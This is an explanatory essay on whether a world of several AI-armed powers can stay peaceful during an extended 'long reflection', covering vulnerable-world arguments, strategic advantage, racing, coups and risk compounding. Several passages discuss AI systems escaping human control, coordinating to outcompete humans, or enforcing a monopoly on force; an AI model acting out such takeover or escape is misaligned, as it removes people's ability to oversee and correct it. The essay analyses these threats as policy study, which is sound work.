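# Whether a multipolar world with advanced AI can stay stable through extended deliberation

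## The question and its terms

A multipolar world is one in which several states, companies or AI systems hold comparable power and none can impose its will on all the rest. The present world roughly fits this definition. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and several companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build the most capable AI. Some philosophers hold that humanity should spend a long time working out what it wants from its future before it takes irreversible steps. That time would be of little use without peace, and people disagree about whether many powers with advanced AI can keep the peace for long enough.

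Some people think a multipolar world with advanced AI cannot stay stable through extended deliberation. They argue that a power that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to strike first, and that every additional owner of a dangerous technology is another possible source of disaster. They think some government or coalition should use a lead in AI to end the rivalry while it still can. Others think that deterrence, mutual inspection and defensive technology could keep such a world stable, and that a bid for dominance is among the most dangerous moves a power could make. Many people on both sides want the deliberation to happen but disagree about which arrangement of power would protect it.

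### What the time is for

The most ambitious version of extended deliberation is the "long reflection", which the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord promoted at Oxford. Hilary Greaves and colleagues gave a standard definition in a research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute (2019), describing it as a period of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in which civilisation dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value. It would come before any momentous, irreversible decision, such as whether to spread to the stars.

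The argument for extended deliberation is ordinary economics. Someone who faces an irreversible choice, and who will soon learn something relevant to it, does better to wait. MacAskill expects humanity to learn something because of its record of moral error. In a 2018 interview, quoted at length in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he pointed to Aristotle, who defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious. People alive now probably hold beliefs that their descendants will find just as appalling. As for which choices should wait, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists several that could become permanent within this century: handing control from humans to AI, creating a world government, giving legal rights to digital beings and dividing resources in space.

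People could try to shortcut deliberation by building a superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and asking it for the answer. MacAskill called it reckless to tell such a system to find out what is right and then do it. He would have AI supply arguments and people judge them, and would hand that judgement over to AI only gradually, if at all.

Waiting also carries risks. The Global Priorities Institute notes in its agenda that later generations may not share the values of those who deferred to them. Lukas Gloor made a sharper objection in an essay that MichaelA also excerpted. He argues that a future controlled by careful, altruistic people who are willing to change their minds has already escaped most of the bad outcomes, and that the worst futures come about when events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. If Gloor is right,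 the people deliberating must still be in charge when the deliberation ends, and it is not enough for humanity to survive until then.

### How long

Proposals for the length of the long reflection vary by a factor of thousands. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's reference wiki, lists several: "centuries (or more)" from Ord, tens of thousands of years from Greaves and colleagues, thousands or millions from the writer Wei Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill. MacAskill gave different figures in two 2018 interviews. In one he imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in the other he suggested a million years.

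These numbers are not forecasts of how long moral philosophy will take. MacAskill reached his by comparing the length of a delay with the time available. The stars will burn for something like a hundred trillion years, so a delay of a million years would use up one part in a hundred million of that time. This comparison helps show how much delay might be worth accepting if the answer depended on it, but it is very little evidence of how much delay is needed.

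MacAskill wanted extinction risk down to basically zero before the reflection began. In *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security?* quotes extensively, Ord likewise has humanity first reach a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low", then reflect, and only then set about fulfilling its potential. (An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through something like permanent tyranny.) The EA Forum entry summarises an objection to this order from Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson. They argue that nearly eliminating existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and human enhancement, which the reflection was supposed to inform. The objection is especially strong against proposals to secure the reflection through a single dominant power,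 because a permanent world government is one of the choices that were meant to wait.

More recent proposals ask for far less time. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, spoke of "maybe a decade or so" in Axios' *First look* (2026). His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that he doubted a decade would be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend for them. The plan therefore allows the pause to continue until that problem is solved.

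The decade also has a more modest purpose, which is to allow time to make AI safe and to spread its benefits and power widely, while keeping a way back if the deal collapses. Nobody expects it to settle questions like the meaning of life by 2040, but it could be the first stage of a longer process. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. He lists the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk among its likely ingredients, but he doesn't specify a duration. *Why viatopia is important* describes one gradual route to it, through a global constitutional convention that its members keep extending as they discover more that they ought to consider. Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading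 List* (2024), doubts that reflection needs to be a distinct phase. It might continue into the deep future, taking up new questions as they arise.

The longer the deliberation, the harder it is to keep the world stable. A yearly risk of catastrophe that humanity would very probably survive for a decade can become near-certain ruin over ten thousand years. Longer periods also require different institutions. A ten-year agreement needs to survive only a few changes of government. No state has ever lasted ten thousand years, so a peace of that length would have to outlast everyone who made it, and probably their countries.

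Calendar years may be a poor measure of deliberation if AI does part of the thinking. Kokotajlo imagines AI systems that think a hundred times faster than people do. He expects social progress to speed up too, but by less than a hundredfold, because the people who have to be persuaded would still think at their old speed. A decade would then be more useful than it sounds, though no one knows how much more.

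### Who holds power

The word "multipolar" covers arrangements as different as two rival superpowers, nine nuclear states, a dozen AI companies, and thousands of AI systems of similar ability. There is no reason to assume these are equally stable. Two powers can concentrate their inspectors on each other, but if one pulls ahead, nobody else is strong enough to restrain it. Nine powers can combine against the strongest, but that adds seven more governments that might miscalculate. With thousands of AI systems, the rest could perhaps contain a single rogue, provided that attacking is not much easier than defending. Anyone who calls multipolarity stable or unstable therefore needs to say which kind they mean.

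In a unipolar world, one state, coalition or AI system can overpower all the others together. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a nuclear-armed state that secretly reaches superintelligence, gets far ahead of every other country and becomes the hegemon. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of the world. A unipolar power might leave other countries to run their own affairs, whereas a singleton has final authority over them. A singleton could be a democratic world federation with sole command of all serious weapons, or an AI, so it need not be a tyranny or even a state.

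The usual route from many powers to one is a decisive strategic advantage, which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The advantage depends on the rivals of the day. A single modern armoured division might have conquered any kingdom in the year 1000, but it could not conquer a medium-sized country today. A power with such an advantage might choose not to use it, but *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* finds it implausible that several groups could each hold one at different times without any of them using it to entrench its influence. In the nearest historical case, the United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world with them, but it is doubtful that its small arsenal would have sufficed. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks this precedent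 would be a poor guide to AI in any case, because most people will not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and an artificial system may have no such reluctance.

Early decisive action means using a lead of this kind, or creating one, to end rivalry before deliberation is complete. Sabotage is one form of it. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, *AI 2040* recommends a deal but also sketches a "Plan B" of sabotaging China. Other proposals are harder to classify. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor doing so. If that coalition got far enough ahead, the world would be unipolar from the outside, but power within the coalition would still be divided.

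Stability also depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend successfully. Biological weapons are the standard worry. If a few people can make and release an engineered pathogen with far fewer resources than it takes to protect everyone from it, offence has the advantage, and each additional capable actor makes the world more dangerous even if nearly all of them are peaceful.

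### How the peace can fail

War between the powers is the most familiar danger. Kokotajlo expects the balance of power to swing wildly towards whichever nation gets superintelligence first. The nation about to lose out can foresee this, and its best time to fight may be before the swing. Because the danger comes from the change in relative power, two rivals could face it even if neither wanted to conquer the other.

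A small group could cause mass harm even without a conflict between states. Kokotajlo thinks misuse by weak actors is mostly manageable, except for bioweapons. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" extends this concern to any technology that would make devastation likely unless governments became far better at preventing it.

The remaining way to fail is a takeover by a state, a small group or an AI system. A government could use its lead to subdue the others. The heads of one to three companies could gain control over most of the world's work while deciding in private what values their systems hold. Kokotajlo adds that governments have less incentive to care about citizens whose labour they no longer need, so mass unemployment would weaken one of the traditional checks on such people. Or the AI systems could escape human control, which he thinks is more likely than not if the present race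 continues. Any of these takeovers might happen without fighting, but each would end the deliberation because one party would have settled the questions for everyone.

Measures against one of these failures can make another more likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its permanent authoritarian controls would make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future would be 95% of what it might have been with the government, and 99% without it. A 10% risk of extinction would make the government the better choice, but the example shows that the safest option need not be the best one. Conversely, Plan A would let companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, which guards against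 takeover but puts powerful systems into more hands.

### Lasting and being stable

A balance of power is stable if, after a shock such as a false alarm, a coup or a sudden technical lead, the parties' own interests and institutions push them back towards peace. A balance that has lasted may not be stable, because it may never have faced a serious shock or may have survived one by luck. The Cold War produced what Dialogue Review calls "four decades of fragile peace", but we can't infer from its length alone whether that peace was stable. Even with a 1% chance of nuclear war every year, a world would have about a two in three chance of getting through forty years without one.

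The aftermath of the shocks is more informative. A *Book review* of *The Precipice* describes the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as a week on the brink, followed by recovery to a more stable state. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link the following year, which is the sort of repair one would hope to see in a stable system. Their recovery is weaker evidence of how they would have handled a different kind of shock, such as one side discovering it could disarm the other.

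Ord draws a related distinction between preserving humanity's potential and protecting it. Preserving it is like fighting the latest fire, while protecting it is like making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. How much protection the deliberators need depends on how long they want to deliberate. For a decade, a balance that happens to last is enough, so some reliance on luck may be tolerable. Over ten thousand years, severe shocks are bound to come, and only a balance that recovers from them, or one that people keep rebuilding, could last that long.

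Stability can also be bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes as an existential catastrophe. And an unstable transition can lead to a stable outcome. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* holds that a period of dramatic shifts in national power cannot last long, but it lists a multipolar world among the stable outcomes, along with a unipolar world and catastrophe. Someone could accept its argument and still believe that several powers could coexist indefinitely if they got through the years when their relative strength was changing fastest.

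The evidence on whether a multipolar world with advanced AI could stay stable through extended deliberation consists of theoretical arguments, risk calculations, strategic models, the history of rival powers, war games, tests and incidents involving AI, work on verification and diplomacy, and one detailed scenario of a negotiated slowdown.

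## Arguments that only a single dominant power can be stable, and the replies

### A discovery that a divided world could not survive

The best-known argument against a divided world starts from the dangers of new technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls bring both benefit and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck.

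Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. This threshold is far short of extinction, but the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity.

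The semi-anarchic condition has three features. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population opposes. Second, no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Most actors care a good deal about money, power or comfort, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too.

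The apocalyptic residual matters most in a scenario that Bostrom calls "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could have closed the physics departments, but the closures would have led people to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, that would still be 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

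Halving the number of destroyers would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows in advance how many destroyers a new technology would need before civilisation fell, and the number might be anywhere from one to ten thousand. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, halving the number of destroyers would prevent collapse in only about 7.5% of cases. Bostrom likewise suggests a reduction in risk of 5% or 10%. The same arithmetic applies to halving the number of people with access to the technology, so modest limits on its spread may protect the world less than one would hope.

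In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, even leaders who want only to protect their own country have a strong reason to attack. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear forces, above all on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. If submarines had been easy to track, missiles easier to destroy on the ground, and launches very hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unharmed. Bostrom lists AI, biological weapons, and swarms of killer drones among the technologies that might create such an incentive to strike first.

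He describes two further kinds of vulnerability. In one, millions of people each do a little damage for ordinary selfish reasons, as in a much worse version of global warming. In the other, a technology has a hidden danger that even careful, well-coordinated people trigger by accident.

Bostrom proposes guarding against small groups with preventive policing that misses almost nobody. His example is a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck, which streams video and sound to AI systems that alert human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Policing at home does not stop governments from attacking one another, and he thinks it might make conflict between them worse. So he also proposes global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when they have powerful reasons not to.

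This is an argument for filling two gaps in governance, not specifically for a single world power. Bostrom accepts that in theory a superpower able to impose a rescue plan on everyone in an emergency would fill the international gap. Strong multilateral institutions would also fill it, and several powers could survive under them if the institutions held up in a crisis. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he adds that nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He claims only to have found one reason among many for more surveillance and stronger global governance.

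The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about Bostrom's paper, he writes that he has seen no data series showing small groups doing more damage over time, whether with guns, germs, planes or computers. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality through history rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 and the nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

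This is decent evidence against a gradual slide into vulnerability, but weaker evidence against a sudden, dangerous discovery. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about explosives, was certain the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen a fire that could warn them of the danger. But a chemist who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sand alight, and the burning magnesium would break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen.

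Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that science should stay open forever. But he argues that the laws of physics alone do not determine how vulnerable a world is. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on its hosts' immune systems. A society can therefore make itself safer. He wants to find ways for markets and liberal institutions to reward protective technology over dangerous technology, perhaps by taxing AI companies for the harms they impose on others.

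A more optimistic reply is that every dangerous technology probably has an antidote, such as a vaccine for a pathogen, and that fast, open research will find antidotes sooner than a cautious world government would. Whether that is enough depends largely on how long civilisation can survive a dangerous technology before its antidote arrives. If ten dangerous technologies lie ahead, each with a single antidote that is equally likely to arrive before or after it, the chance that all ten antidotes come first is about one in a thousand. Faster research might cut the wait for a vaccine from ten years to one, but that wouldn't help if somebody released the pathogen in the first week.

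Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of his remedies because he thinks people already know them. Hanson objects that anyone looking for new reasons to want more governance should look just as hard for new reasons to fear it. Some are easy to find. A world government would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it a reason to crush dissent and hold back harmless inventions that might enrich its opponents. It would want better weapons than anyone else, so it might itself search for "black balls", Bostrom's term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. An AI that watched everyone on Earth and could send armed police to any address would be very useful to a dictator, or to an AI that had stopped obeying people.

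A powerful government may also choose to do harm. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population in the 1970s, and it took an invasion by Vietnam to remove them. Under a world government, there would be no outside state to intervene.

Bostrom himself warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that a surveillance system built for emergencies creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". But he thinks it may be too late to start building such a system when the danger appears, since a dangerous discovery could spread within days and states can take decades to agree. He suggests a system that runs only when several independent parties give permission. That would be a sensible precaution, but it works only if those parties are strong enough to refuse, which brings back some of the division of power that centralizing power was supposed to overcome.

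### Whether a hostile balance can last

The vulnerable world hypothesis depends on a discovery that may not be possible, but another argument assumes only that rivalry continues for a long time. People who expect a single power to prevail often doubt that there is a plausible alternative. In the alternative they describe, hostile great powers would have to keep missiles pointed at one another forever while building ever more capable AI. Either no power could ever gain a large enough lead to disarm the rest, or every leader who had the chance would have to decline it. The balance would also have to hold as the rivals spread into space, still armed.

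The argument depends on the rivals staying hostile and on one of them eventually gaining a decisive lead, using it to dominate the others, and staying dominant. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the others are true.

Hostility between powers can end without one ruling the other. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, but a war between them is now almost unthinkable. Some people who predict a unipolar world have this kind of peace in mind, or a coalition that every major power joins by choice. So people who agree that the present rivalry can't last forever may want very different things to replace it.

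The assumption about a decisive lead is more plausible with AI than it was for most of the nuclear age. Around 1950, when weapons were changing very fast, Bertrand Russell forecast world war or world government by the end of the century. After hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles arrived, no one built a dependable defence against them, and the balance settled. AI could make weapons change that fast again. Even submarines may have been less safe than most strategists believed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that the Americans could, for a time, identify each Soviet submarine and knew exactly where it was.

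Whether supremacy would last is just as important as whether it would arise, though people tend to discuss it less. Suppose that each decade a multipolar world has a 5% chance of becoming unipolar, and a unipolar world has a 5% chance of breaking up. Over the very long run, the world would spend half its time in each condition. If the chance of a break-up were instead 0.1% per decade, the world would spend about 98% of its time under one power. The argument holds only if something like the second case is true. In 2000 the United States had no military equal, but its lead has since shrunk. Those who expect lasting unipolarity have in mind a much firmer kind of supremacy, in which AI systems that never retire enforce a worldwide monopoly on force.

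Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has suggested that unipolarity looks like the natural end point partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. A ruler giving orders is much easier to picture than the customs, alliances and markets through which thousands of parties restrain one another. In *Distributed vs centralized agents*, he argues that centralised agents are more efficient, while distributed ones are more robust, meaning they cope better with situations nobody predicted. A centralised group depends on its leader, so anyone who impersonates or corrupts the leader can take over the whole group. Ngo admits that robustness is hard to formalise, and his account is still tentative.

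A commenter on Ngo's post replied that a central power can emerge even if nobody wants one. The commenter argued that the multipolar period will end when one AI becomes able to stop the others from progressing, because even a benevolent AI could not let a rival with different aims overtake it. If two AIs reached this point together, the commenter added, they would join forces against the rest.

In the same discussion, the writer Wei Dai suggested that AIs with identical values, perhaps copies of one system, might cooperate so well that they outcompeted everyone else without needing a leader. The result would look multipolar, with many separate agents, but only one set of values would survive. Ngo replied that such AIs might still not trust each other, because each might be unsure whether the others still shared its values and would then prefer to hold resources itself. This would matter less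 if AIs could reliably inspect each other's values, which people cannot do.

Multipolar systems have lasted in the past. Sovereign states have coexisted in Europe since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and species of plankton have competed for far longer without one displacing the rest. Neither case involved a competitor that could redesign its own mind, as an advanced AI might. The European history can also be read as either durable plurality or slow consolidation, since the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 more or less sovereign states in 1648 and around seven countries now occupy the same territory.

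A more specific reason to expect several powers to remain is that a decisive lead requires AI capability to double in a short time compared with the gap between competitors. If one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and AI systems do the research and double their own capability every three months, the leader is always twice as capable as the rival. With a doubling every week, the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. These numbers are crude, since nobody can measure capability on a single scale, but they show how two people who assume different doubling times can look at the same race and expect opposite outcomes.

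Training new models, making chips and building power stations all take time and could slow the doublings. If each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, the leader slows down and the others catch up. Extra intelligence might or might not make up for these delays. The disagreement is about how fast progress would be, which theory alone cannot settle.

A leader would also have to turn its ability into control while the lead lasted. Winning elections or cornering markets would probably take too long. A cyberattack on the rivals' computers would be much quicker, so good computer security could help keep the world multipolar. But defences that keep out a dangerous AI would also keep out a benevolent one, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a benevolent AI will win the race and restrain the others.

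The leader also has to be able to beat its rivals combined. A power twice as strong as each of three others would lose to all three together, and they have strong reason to ally before it grows further. European states often contained an ambitious neighbour in this way. But a coalition might form too late if a lead opened within weeks or in secret. The argument that one power will inevitably dominate is therefore strongest for a very fast intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI while outsiders don't know how far the leader has got. It is much weaker if progress is slower and everyone can see it.

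### Racing, takeover and the single point of failure

Competition could also destroy a multipolar world without a war. A developer that spends six more months testing its AI gives its rivals six months to catch up. Bostrom describes a leader who must either launch an AI before it is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Companies and armies face similar pressure to let AI make decisions, because human approval is slow. Each of these choices may be reasonable for the people who make it, but together they could leave AI systems in control of most of the world before anyone knows what those systems will do with it.

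Bostrom shows how strong this pressure can be with a variation on a real case. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. Suppose the calculations had given a 1% chance of ending all life, and the physicists needed another ten years to settle the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler would not, and Bostrom thinks they might have decided to go ahead.

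The pressure might continue even after people had learned to build AIs that behave well. AIs that spend part of their effort on human welfare could lose ground over many generations to AIs that spend all of theirs on growth. A dominant power could escape both problems because it would have no competitors. It could test its AIs for as long as it liked and forbid the kinds that would otherwise win by neglecting people.

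From the point of view of AI safety, the best thing about unipolarity is that the dominant power has no rival to race, but this is true only once it has won. A bid for dominance is itself a race, probably a frantic one. Developers also accept more risk when they expect losing to be worse. Almost any gamble looks worthwhile if coming second means permanent subjection, but there is much less reason to cut corners if it means a smaller share of the market. Governments that believe the world must end up with one master are therefore likely to make the race more dangerous.

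With several AIs of similar power, people can also learn from failure. If a bad system does some damage, the others contain it, and its developers try to do better next time. If a single AI controlled the world and failed, people would have no chance to try again. This reply works only if defence can roughly keep pace with attack.

A single centre of power is also a better target for people trying to take control. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. Until now, anyone who tried to take over a country has needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and many coups have failed because too few of them did. AI that could do the work of both would make their refusal matter less. If the world had one leading AI project, its director, the head of its government or someone who had tampered with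 its training could try to capture everything at once. If there were several projects, anyone who captured one would still face others with powerful AI of their own and a strong interest in resisting.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers a smaller version of this choice. It tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. But Forethought is very uncertain about this, and thinks it more useful to improve whichever arrangement comes about than to push for a merger. The worry about concentrated power would presumably be stronger for a global monopoly, since no outside project would be left to resist it.

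### From instability to early action

Even if these arguments are right and a multipolar world is unstable, it doesn't follow that anyone should end it. The balance might hold long enough to negotiate something better, and an attempt to replace it could go wrong.

To justify early decisive action, one has to believe that it would work, that the winner would allow humanity to deliberate afterwards, and that the attempt would not start the war it was supposed to prevent. Arguments that a multipolar world is unstable do not support any of these beliefs.

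A government that used AI to overpower rival states could defeat them and then lose control to its own systems. It would have to trust AI with weapons and strategy, and would probably be in too much of a hurry to test it properly. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that would-be dictators would have to rely on AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time, so an attempted human takeover would also make an AI takeover much easier. The same is likely true of a state that tries to subdue other states.

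Assuming that the winner would permit deliberation is optimistic about human nature. Leaders who had just won a contest for world dominance would find it easy to trust their own judgement. They would have won through secrecy, speed and a willingness to use force, which would prepare them poorly for hosting an open debate about what humanity should value. Secrecy also favours governments that can restrict where their researchers go and whom they talk to, so less free countries have a better chance of building a hidden lead. A would-be hegemon could promise in advance to share power, but nobody could enforce the promise once it had won.

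A bid for AI dominance could also provoke a war, because a government about to lose its nuclear deterrent may strike first. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence, relies on a milder version of this reaction, in which each power threatens to sabotage a rival's bid.

If each of the three assumptions has a 70% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is about one in three. In practice they interact. Greater secrecy, for instance, might lower the risk of a pre-emptive attack, but it would also exclude the outsiders who could have demanded a share of power in advance. A one-in-three chance might still be worth taking if waiting were almost certain to end in catastrophe. Theoretical argument can identify the assumptions on which the decision depends, but estimating their probabilities requires facts about AI, governments and weapons.

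Someone can expect a single power to prevail and still want AI development to stop. On one such view, it should stop no later than when one country or coalition can overpower all the others, because governments can then no longer say that they have to keep going because their rivals will. Keeping the peace and preventing anyone from building superintelligence is a fairly narrow task, and large numbers of AIs about as capable as human experts might manage it. It would be far riskier to let those AIs design successors, which would design successors in turn, until no human could understand the most powerful minds in the world.

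People who take this view would much prefer governments to agree on a pause before anyone can dominate, and they see a pause after one side has won as a fallback. They think five or ten years, or about two elections, is too little time for the public to understand and consent to such a transfer of power, and they would rather leave the decision to later generations. The danger is that a dominant power would enjoy its position and never let the pause end. Governments could reduce that danger by fixing a date in advance, perhaps a century away, on which development would resume unless a large majority voted against it.

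A serious difficulty with the fallback is that any AIs able to stop every great power from breaking the peace would also be too strong for people to overrule by force. Humanity's future would then depend on those AIs behaving well, so people would have to solve much of the alignment problem before the pause began.

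## How low the yearly risk must be, and when acting early is the better bet

A world with several powers doesn't have to be perfectly safe to host a long deliberation. How much risk it can tolerate each year depends on how many years the deliberation takes. Suppose every year carries the same chance, r, of a catastrophe that would end the deliberation, whether through war, an engineered pandemic or a takeover. The chance of getting through T years is then:

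S(T) = (1 − r)^T

With a yearly risk of 1%, the world has a 99% chance of getting through the first year, about a 98% chance of getting through the first two (99% of 99%), and so on. The yearly risks in this table are illustrative.

| Yearly risk | Survival over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

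The longer deliberation lasts, the lower the yearly risk must be. To have a 90% chance of success, people could accept a yearly risk of about 1 in 95 for a decade, but only 1 in 9,500 for a millennium and 1 in 95,000 for ten thousand years. This is why MacAskill insists on a near-zero risk of extinction.

Natural disasters alone might wipe out humanity over the million years he sometimes suggested. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of this happening in any given year is less than 1 in 870,000. If the risk were that high, humanity would have only a one in three chance of lasting a million years, even without any human-made dangers.

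Small risks are easy to misjudge when they recur often. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project to limit the existential risk from each leading AI company to, for example, 1% a month. That compounds to about 11% a year, and over ten years a single company at the limit would leave the world a 30% chance of survival. Such a limit might make sense for a short, dangerous transition, but not for a decade of deliberation.

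### When the risk changes

The yearly risk is unlikely to stay the same for a thousand years, but the chance of survival can still be estimated from the sum of the yearly risks. If each is small and they add up to H, the chance is about e^(−H), which is 37% when H is 1 and less than 1% when H is 5. Humanity could deliberate indefinitely only if the sum stayed below some limit however many years passed.

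The world has a chance of surviving forever only if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every century, the yearly risks never add up to more than about 1.44, and the world has a 24% chance of surviving forever. If it instead falls to half its starting level after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on, it still shrinks towards zero, but too slowly. The chance of survival is then about 9% after 1,000 years and 1% after 10,000, and it keeps falling. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, catastrophe is eventually certain if the risk falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed, or more slowly.

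If the yearly risk keeps rising, humanity is unlikely to survive a long wait. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which AI speeds up economic growth without reducing existential risk. The yearly risk depends on the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by the same amount each year while the economy grows exponentially. If it started at 0.1% and rose by 0.01 percentage points a year, the chance of survival would be over 98% after ten years, 55% after a hundred and under 1% after three hundred.

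### Dangers that grow with time and dangers that come with change

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks, which come from being in a situation, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. If nobody can deflect them, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk arises only when the transition begins, and it doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes.

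Two hostile nuclear powers face a state risk, which accumulates with every year they confront each other. Building the first superintelligence or trying to disarm every rival carries a step risk, which comes from the act itself. People who deliberate before building superintelligence therefore accumulate state risk, and they still face the step risk if they later build it. Tom Davidson argues that a pause could even make that later step more dangerous.

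Gan applies the distinction to AI development. If a company spreads the same progress over more months, people spend longer living with systems that may misbehave, and each advance is as dangerous as before. A complete pause removes the step risk while it lasts, but people keep using the existing systems. Delay makes the step safer only if people use the time to learn how to take it safely.

In Gan's scenario, which takes its main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, a company racing through 18 months of rapid progress has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. That chance can fall to 8% if the company first spends up to a year on safety research and keeps putting spare computing power into safety afterwards. But this depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the company could not meet both his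 limit on monthly risk and his one-year limit on delay.

Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his book, and that is a reason to be patient. But the state risk might be much higher during a pause that begins after several rivals have acquired powerful AI, because they could use it to build weapons and attack one another's computers while they deliberated about superintelligence.

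### Whether to expect the risk to fall

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", when a civilisation can destroy itself but may not yet have the wisdom to avoid it. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the hope that such a period will soon end. He uses the example of a 20% risk of extinction per century, or about 0.22% a year. If that risk never changed, humanity would survive about four more centuries on average.

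A time of perils leaves much hope of a long future only if it is short and the risk afterwards is very low. At Thorstad's rate, the chance of reaching safety is 64% if the perils last two centuries, 11% if they last ten, and about 1 in 70,000 if they last fifty. He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do.

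Thorstad thinks people have given weak reasons to expect a short time of perils. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how this would cut the risk many times over. Greater unity would help governments care about everyone instead of only their own citizens. But the largest countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so he thinks unity could make safety at most twenty times as important to them. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but he doubts that a few people on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to control Earth.

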